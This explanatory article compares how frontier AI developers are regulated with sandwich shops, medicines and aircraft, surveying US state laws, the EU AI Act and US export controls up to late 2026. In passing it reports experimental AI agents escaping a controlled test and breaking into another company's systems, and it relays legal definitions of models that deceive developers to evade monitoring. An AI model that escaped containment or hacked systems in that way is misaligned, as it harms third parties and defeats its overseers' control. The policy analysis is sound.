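# How the regulation of frontier AI developers compares with medicines, aircraft, food and tobacco, and whether they are under-regulated

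## The claim that AI is regulated less than a sandwich shop

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually define these "frontier models" by the amount of computation used to train them. Governments started writing rules for these companies in the 2020s, and the rules differ considerably between the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. Makers of food, medicines and aircraft, whose products can also kill people, answer to regulators with decades of experience.

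Since 2023, critics have summed up this contrast by saying that a company building a frontier model faces fewer rules than a shop selling sandwiches. Some add that the AI industry has used its influence to keep rules away. Scientists, journalists and the president of Microsoft have all made the comparison.

### Versions of the comparison, 2023 to 2026

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the regulation of AI with that of sandwiches in written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023. He named nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as risky technologies that governments had regulated reasonably well, and added that food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations cover sandwiches than cover AI systems (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). That September he told a London technology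 festival, "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems." Taylor reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (2023) that Russell partly blamed Big Tech, which had told governments for decades that regulation stifles innovation. He was mainly criticizing the United States and Britain, and pointed out that China already had rules for generative AI.

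Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has similarly said that the most powerful technology in the world should have at least as much regulation as a carton of milk (Brown, *AI will revolutionise our lives like nothing since the printing press*, 2024). Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician who teaches and researches AI safety, wrote in the Times Union that a New York street vendor needs a licence, a food safety course and a health department inspection, while a company with enough money and talent could train a powerful model without even writing a safety plan (*We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence*, 2025). Since 1 January 2026, however, developers in California with annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, *Zooming In On AI*, 2026).

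The claim's most persistent user is probably Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In December 2025 he told Tech Brew, in *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025), that AI was "less regulated than sandwiches" and that he wanted an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. At the World Economic Forum a month later, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), he told a story about a health inspector who finds 53 rats in a café kitchen. In the version he told in July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, the inspector finds 18 rats and the story has a new ending. The owner promises to sell no sandwiches, only an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds and an AI that can make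 bioweapons for terrorists, and the inspector has to reply that all of this is legal. Shortly before this telling, OpenAI had disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

In August 2026, Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, gave a more careful version of the claim in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). He repeated Russell's quip that OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer rules to follow than a San Francisco sandwich shop, but said it is less true since California passed its law on frontier AI, though still true at the federal level. In an October BBC interview, covered in MyJoyOnline's *AI is less regulated than milk, says Microsoft president*, Smith repeated his comparison with milk and added washing machines.

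### A factual claim and a judgement

The sandwich shop comparison combines two claims. The first is that AI developers face fewer or weaker rules than other dangerous industries, which anyone can check by comparing the laws. The second is that these rules are weaker than the risks warrant. Judging that also requires a view of how dangerous frontier models are and of the drawbacks of stricter rules.

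Someone can accept that AI is regulated less than a sandwich shop and still deny that it is under-regulated. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in late 2025 (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*). Tegmark asked whether it was reasonable to regulate superintelligence less than sandwiches. Ball replied that America over-regulates sandwiches. He argued that the restaurant probably uses computers to order its ham, but nobody regulates computers for that purpose, because rules shouldn't be written at the level of a general-purpose technology. Conversely, AI law could be as extensive as the food code and still be inadequate if Tegmark is right that a mistake with superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war.

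Ball also disputed the facts. A developer whose model causes death, injury or loss of property through recklessness or gross negligence has to answer for it in civil court, and people have already sued OpenAI and Google over physical harm from chatbots. Orzechowski and colleagues make the broader point that courts and agencies apply existing consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and antitrust law to AI. On this evidence, Tegmark's inspector is wrong to let everything through. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further, arguing that the old general law of torts, contracts and crimes is ready for AI as it stands, and that special statutes mostly "entrench incumbents" and become outdated.

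Lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst cases. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and recover only a sliver of their losses. Ball conceded that such "tail risks", meaning very unlikely and very large harms, are a classic reason for governments to act beforehand. Dickinson's examples of panicked overreaction run from the printing press to the elevator, but an elevator can only kill the people near it, so his history is weak evidence about this kind of harm.

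Ball and Tegmark then disagreed mostly about timing. Ball said Americans normally build a technology, use it, let the courts deal with the harms, and write standards once they have experience to base them on. He expected AI to follow the same path over a decade or more. Tegmark thought this approach was fine for cars and fire but terrible for hydrogen bombs, where even one mistake is too many. The second claim therefore depends on whether frontier models are more like cars or hydrogen bombs, and people change their minds about that. Ball, for example, opposed a California safety bill in 2024. After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step that did far better than earlier models on biology and cyber-related tasks, he supported the narrower bill that became California's current law.

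### What a regulator can do

"Regulation" covers several quite different powers, and an industry can face one of them in full force and another hardly at all.

| Tool | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Keeps a product off the market until a regulator has judged the evidence and said yes | A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it |
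| Certification | Establishes that a design, a factory or an operator meets set standards | The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before airlines carry passengers in it |
| Inspection | Sends officials to look at the premises | A health inspector checks a restaurant kitchen for rats |
| Incident reporting | Obliges a company to tell an authority about accidents or dangerous failures within a fixed time | An airline has to notify US accident investigators immediately after a crash |
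| Independent investigation | Gives the search for causes to people who neither made nor approved the product | The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the aviation regulator, investigates crashes |
| Power to stop or recall | Takes a product out of use | Aviation authorities ground an aircraft type when a dangerous fault appears |
| Liability | Makes a company pay for harm after it has happened, if a court so decides | A diner with food poisoning sues the restaurant |

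Approval and certification apply before anyone gets hurt, while liability applies afterwards, although the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance. Smith's requests of October 2026 closely match this table. He wanted emergency brakes on AI systems, a legal duty to write incident reports and tell victims, and a decision on when outside evaluators must sign off a model before release. *I mléko je regulovanější než AI, stěžuje si prezident Microsoftu*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that he also told ITV that governments should be able to switch AI systems off the way they ground aircraft, and that developers should be legally responsible for catastrophic misuse if they were negligent.

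The sandwich comparison is weaker on the power to stop sales. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. A health inspector can close a kitchen but cannot order a worldwide withdrawal. In *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), Smith said that officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market, that Anthropic had refused, and that export control was the only regulatory tool the government had. Legal experts doubted that the order would have survived a challenge, since Congress never designed export controls for software that customers reach over the internet. Fable 5 was available again within weeks.

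Smith called the result "regulation without transparent or complete rules". A café owner can look up what will get the café closed, but Anthropic had no published standard to look up. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe this reliance on laws written for other purposes as a debt that grows with each improvisation. "Less regulated" is therefore a slightly misleading description of the federal position, because officials had a drastic power and used it, but had almost no routine system for telling companies beforehand what to do.

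### Why the number of rules is a poor measure

Russell's Senate testimony starts by counting the rules on a sandwich's ingredients, preparation, hygiene, storage and labelling. The number of rules is close to useless as a measure of how tightly an industry is controlled. If Congress passed a single sentence forbidding the sale of any frontier model until an agency had found it safe, AI developers would still have far fewer rules than a sandwich shop, but they would be much more tightly controlled. Counting can also make AI seem more regulated than it is. Dickinson cites a tracker that lists more than 150 federal AI bills from the 2023–2024 Congress, but bills have no legal force until they become law.

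Russell's testimony also offers a better basis for comparison, which is who must prove that a product is safe, and when. He argued that in all the industries he listed, the provider has to show that the product meets specified safety criteria before selling it, and "if that's not possible, so be it". This describes medicines and aircraft well but sandwiches badly, because a health department licenses and inspects the kitchen and nobody approves the sandwich. The FDA for AI that Tegmark asks for would be much stricter than café rules, so the comparison with a café makes his proposal sound more modest than it is.

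The economic argument has the same flaw. Russell noted that restaurants need about ten permits and government-mandated training for every employee, yet some 50,000 new ones still open in the United States each year. Kahn made a similar point with San Francisco's 3,000 restaurants, in response to a warning from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, that an AI agency would leave models waiting in long queues for testing. The restaurants show that an industry can stay crowded under many small rules, but they are weak evidence about an approval system, in which one pending decision can hold up a product altogether.

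Ball and Tegmark also disagreed about what a developer would have to prove. Ball objected that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for statements they can check, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a given standard, and never for proof that a plane won't crash. Nobody has a list of such statements for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the company should carry this burden, as a drug maker does when it runs a trial and reports how often each side effect occurs. Russell had conceded part of the difficulty in 2023, when he wrote that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He proposed banning specific behaviour instead, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. A violation would mean immediate removal from the market and, in the version he gave in London, a fine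 of 10% of the developer's annual revenue.

Some critics think the comparison focuses on the wrong problem. Speaking beside Tegmark at the World Economic Forum, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, traced the risks to a handful of companies that hold most of the data and computing power. Food and drug rules do little about that concentration, because they cover product safety and leave market power to competition law.

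### Regulatory capture and its two directions

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. People who accuse AI companies of it often mean opposite things.

The older meaning, entry-barrier capture, comes from the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper Dickinson quotes for its conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An established firm may want rules because they can keep competitors out. One of Stigler's examples was occupational licensing, which benefits people already in a trade by making newcomers meet conditions to enter it. Established firms have a political advantage because a few firms each gain a lot from a bad rule, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth a fight. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*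 (2026) reprints remarks Mark Zuckerberg made in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for Facebook. He said that a large company has the resources to comply with more rules, and that a smaller one just starting out might find it harder. Sacks accuses Anthropic of using regulation to keep out competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company favours rules that exempt smaller developers.

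In their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss called the opposite case corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens, delays or prevents rules. Critics who make the sandwich shop comparison allege this kind of capture. Tegmark said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* that US AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards".

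Carpenter and Moss thought that people claim regulatory capture far too easily, often only because an industry liked the outcome. They argued that the accuser has to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. The accuser also has to show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak capture, where the rules still do the public more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation.

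By this test, lobbying alone does not prove either kind of capture of AI regulation, because firms lobby both for rules they want and against rules they fear. The evidence has to show which way a firm pushed and what changed. Thin rules also prove little, because legislatures are slow to regulate every new technology. In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast, President Trump said he did not want to restrict AI companies because he feared coming second to China. An official who sincerely believes that could oppose restrictions without being lobbied. Russell would answer that the belief itself came from the industry. He joked in London that tech companies seem to have put something in officials' earpieces that repeats the message every night. Such influence may be real, but it is much harder to document than a clause that disappears from a bill after a meeting.

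## The rules that bind frontier AI developers at the end of 2026

Congress has passed no law aimed at frontier models. The rules that bind their developers in December 2026 come mainly from California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add theirs in January. Most of these rules require a company to publish a document on how it manages the worst risks and to report certain accidents. None of these places requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

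### California's law and its definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers, and only they can be fined.

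SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, and the definition excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide therefore wouldn't meet the definition, however badly its developer behaved.

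A large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

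Under SB 53, developers pick their own thresholds, so one that set them absurdly high, described them honestly and stuck to them would probably comply. But a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about it. Before 2026, the frameworks were voluntary commitments that companies could quietly drop.

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is surprisingly narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed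 to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. No one is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in probably depends on the clause about deception.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. One such fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue line. A frontier developer below the line still has to report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it.

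SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who warn the authorities or their managers about catastrophic risk. The protection covers only people whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, although California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report violations.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, which adopted California's computation and revenue thresholds, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The biggest difference is that New York requires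 faster incident reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if its own inquiry is unfinished. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. If the developer is privately held, the statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can fine developers $1,000 a day for not filing. Wiley Rein notes that it can also write rules, including extra reporting requirements. This power could matter more in the long run than the fines, because officials could tighten the reporting duties without a new statute.

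Illinois went furthest of the states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. It has the same thresholds as California's law and the same 72-hour deadline and fines as New York's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework start a year later. Developers share the cost of running the scheme through fees.

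Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer would pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, examine the company's internal controls, and report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

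The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which largely means whether it has a framework and follows it. The auditor doesn't have to determine whether a model is safe. This is roughly what a financial auditor does with a company's accounts, and it could catch a developer that skips its own tests but not one whose tests are too easy. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits and assessments of AI systems (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent audits, according to Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois was still the only state listed with yearly compliance audits for frontier developers in a November survey of state duties by Tam, a lawyer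 at Baker McKenzie.

Connecticut's rules are much narrower. One section of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has protected safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation since 1 October 2026, and it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel by 1 January 2027. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model escaping its developer's control.

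According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice, since developers operate in all three. That standard could still disappear, because the Trump administration wants a federal law to replace the state laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place "general-purpose AI models" on the European market, wherever the companies are based. All must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold.

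Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. The risks include large-scale harm from weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This list is considerably wider than California's, and it doesn't depend on a single incident killing or injuring more than 50 people. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

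These duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from that date, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

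It is uncertain how strictly the AI Office will enforce the rules. It has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects it to use its formal powers only if these talks fail. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the AI Omnibus. It mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The dates for the duties on frontier models did not change. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a developer's own chatbot generally has one European supervisor instead of 27 national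 ones. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
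| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General |
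| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 (since October 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Protect whistleblowers, and for large developers run an anonymous reporting channel | None | $1,000 per violation | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and keep models secure | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission's AI Office |

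### Britain and China

Britain has no statute aimed at frontier models. Its existing regulators apply the laws they already enforce to AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers.

China comes closest to approval before sale. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The assessment mostly concerns what the service will write, such as content that could undermine the state, and much less what it could help someone build. A company that doesn't offer its model to the public in China is exempt.

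### What American developers have only promised

The federal government's own policy relies on developers' consent. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which says "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It sets up a voluntary process in which the government can examine a new model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May would have allowed 90 days (BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order also states that it gives no authority to create licences, permits or clearance before release.

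In September Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. It leaves room for later regulation but consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing" (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). No authority could fine a company just for skipping the audits.

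Government testing before release is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing in the United States, and AISI does it in Britain. No law obliges a developer to give AISI a model, and Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it before release. SB 53 requires large developers to publicly disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but California can't require developers to include them.

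Developers have often given testers access without a legal duty to do so. A defender of this system could argue that it has therefore worked reasonably well, and that testers who depend on cooperation may learn more than inspectors with a warrant. But the developers most likely to refuse access are those in a hurry or with something to hide, and a voluntary system cannot compel them to grant it.

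### Stopping a model with export-control law

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the administration signed the order disclaiming any power to license AI models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a private notice that a particular export requires a government licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities.

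Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, and said that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry (LBC, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic also made four commitments on cooperation with the government, including one on access to models before release (GovConWire).

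Legal experts had several reasons to doubt that the order was lawful. Commerce based it partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and partly on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using them to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and a bill to extend its powers to remote access was still pending in Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government has since lifted it, so the courts may never rule on its legality.

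The order was also secret. Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It adds that without wider safety rules, Commerce may have no option but "one-off, private directives".

On the day that Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. It was not an order, but it was close to one because it came from a department that had just shut down a competitor's best product, and OpenAI seems to have understood that.

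### Whether existing law is enough

Ball and Dickinson argued, in different forms, that existing law already covers AI. That argument gets some support from the June episode, when two frontier models came off the market within a day under an old law.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, AI companies will have a strong reason to contain their experiments better, however SB 53 defines a critical safety incident.

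Product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even without proof of carelessness, is also moving towards covering AI. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, in a case about a teenager's suicide. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive that explicitly treats software as a product is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

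Consumer protection law can punish a developer that misleads customers about what its product does. Lawmakers can also use this existing law to enforce new duties. The Connecticut Act that protects whistleblowers also requires AI companions to have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and makes a violation an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

Existing law still has gaps. A lawsuit needs a victim who can prove what happened, but the developer usually holds the records. General law doesn't oblige a company to tell anyone that its model misbehaved in the laboratory, or that someone stole its weights, until there is some harm or a court case. General law is also hard to apply to a danger that hasn't yet hurt anybody. Export controls did reach such a danger, but only because the Commerce Department stretched the meaning of "export" to cover people using a chatbot.

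Several members of Congress evidently think there is a gap in the law. Two pending bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bills are fairly weak evidence of a gap, since legislators often propose to ban things that are already illegal.

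Opponents of new statutes argue more convincingly that these laws don't prevent much either. SB 53 was in force in July 2026, and it didn't stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. A law that makes companies publish their plans can help regulators, employees and courts hold them to those plans, but it has no direct effect on a model that gets out. This is an argument against relying on disclosure, but not for leaving things to the courts, because courts can't create some of the missing tools by themselves, such as a duty to report thefts.

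Dickinson's worry that special statutes protect incumbents also does not apply well to these laws. The heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden established firms and mostly leave start-ups alone.

### Bills before Congress

None of the federal bills on frontier models is law. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, much as state laws do. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring). This would give officials explicit power to do what they improvised in June, and a published test for when to use it. The power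 would also cover unreleased models, which export controls cover only awkwardly.

The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Democratic Representative Ted Lieu, is narrower. It would require the companies it covers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. It would probably do little about a model that has already copied itself onto other people's computers, because the developer can switch off only the systems it controls.

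Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September 2026, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Their definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Current models arguably meet parts of this definition, since AI writes most of the leading developers' code and models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on whether a system must meet all the criteria or only some.

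The prospects of all three are unclear. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump remains president and has resisted anything that could slow the industry. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws, and AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. Any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

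### Which tools apply to frontier models, and where

A frontier AI developer in December 2026 faces some form of incident reporting, inspection and liability, depending on where it operates. Outside China, it can sell its models without prior approval.

| Tool | Where it applies to frontier models |
|---|---|
| Approval before sale | China, for services offered to the public, with a focus on content. Not in the United States, the EU or Britain |
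| Certification | Not in the United States, the EU or Britain. Illinois's audits will come closest from 2028, but the auditor checks compliance and doesn't certify the model |
| Inspection | The EU, where the AI Office can demand documents and test models. In the United States and Britain, CAISI and AISI test models only if the developer agrees |
| Incident reporting | California and the EU now, with New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
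| Independent investigation | Not in the United States, the EU or Britain. No body there has a legal mandate to find the causes of AI accidents, as crash investigators do for aircraft |
| Power to stop or recall | The EU, in serious cases. In the United States the government has used export controls, on uncertain legal grounds |
| Liability | The United States, the EU and Britain, through the ordinary courts and after the harm |

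## Food: a sandwich shop and an AI developer compared

Kahn's version of the comparison uses sandwich shops in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters. The city is therefore a good place to test the comparison by following a new shop and a new frontier model through the rules that apply to each.

### Opening the shop

Suppose someone has found a location and registered a business. If the kitchen needs building work, the next step is usually a plan check. According to the City of San Francisco's *Plan Check*, the owner submits scale drawings, the health department reviews them for a fee, and inspectors visit when the work is 80% finished and again at the end.

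The owner also has to apply for a health permit at least a month before opening, according to the City of San Francisco's *Get a health permit to open a restaurant*. At least one person must hold a food safety manager's certificate, and almost everyone else who works with food needs a food handler card, which requires a course and a test. Anyone who buys the shop has to apply for a new health permit. To sell beer, the shop also needs a state liquor licence, which the city says usually takes three to six months and involves a background investigation.

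California's food handler course covers the major allergens, and the California Legislature's *CA SB68* added sesame to the list. Since 1 July 2026, the law has also required some restaurants to give customers written notice of the allergens in their food. This requirement applies only to chains with 20 or more locations, according to the Ventura County Environmental Health Division's *Major Food Allergen Disclosure Requirements for Food Facilities*, so a single independent shop is exempt.

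An AI developer in the same city needs no permit to train a frontier model or sell access to it, and none of its staff need a qualification in AI safety. Under SB 53, it must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model (Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*), and a large developer must already have a safety framework on its website. The developer can release the model as soon as it publishes the report, without waiting for any official to read it.

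| Step | Sandwich shop in San Francisco | Frontier AI developer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The health department reviews the kitchen plans and inspects the work | Ordinary building rules |
| Staff | A certified food safety manager, and food handler cards for almost everyone else | No required qualification |
| Permission to start | Health permit | None |
| Information for the public | Result of the last inspection, and allergens in large chains | A report on each new model, and a safety framework from large developers |
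| Routine checks | City inspectors | None |
| Serious danger | Fix it at once or close | Report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

### Nobody approves the sandwich

Once a sandwich shop in California has its permit, it can invent a sandwich and sell it minutes later, but a frontier developer has to publish a new report for each new model. California therefore requires more of the developer for each new product, so the slogan that the shop is more heavily regulated is wrong on this measure.

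The ham, however, comes from a slaughterhouse, which can't sell meat to the public until a government inspector has examined the animal before and after slaughter and passed the carcass. This is the closest that ordinary food comes to approval before sale. It works because a trained inspector can recognize most of the visible problems that would make a carcass unfit to eat. Salmonella isn't visible, so regulators eventually needed another method for it.

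### Hazard plans in food factories

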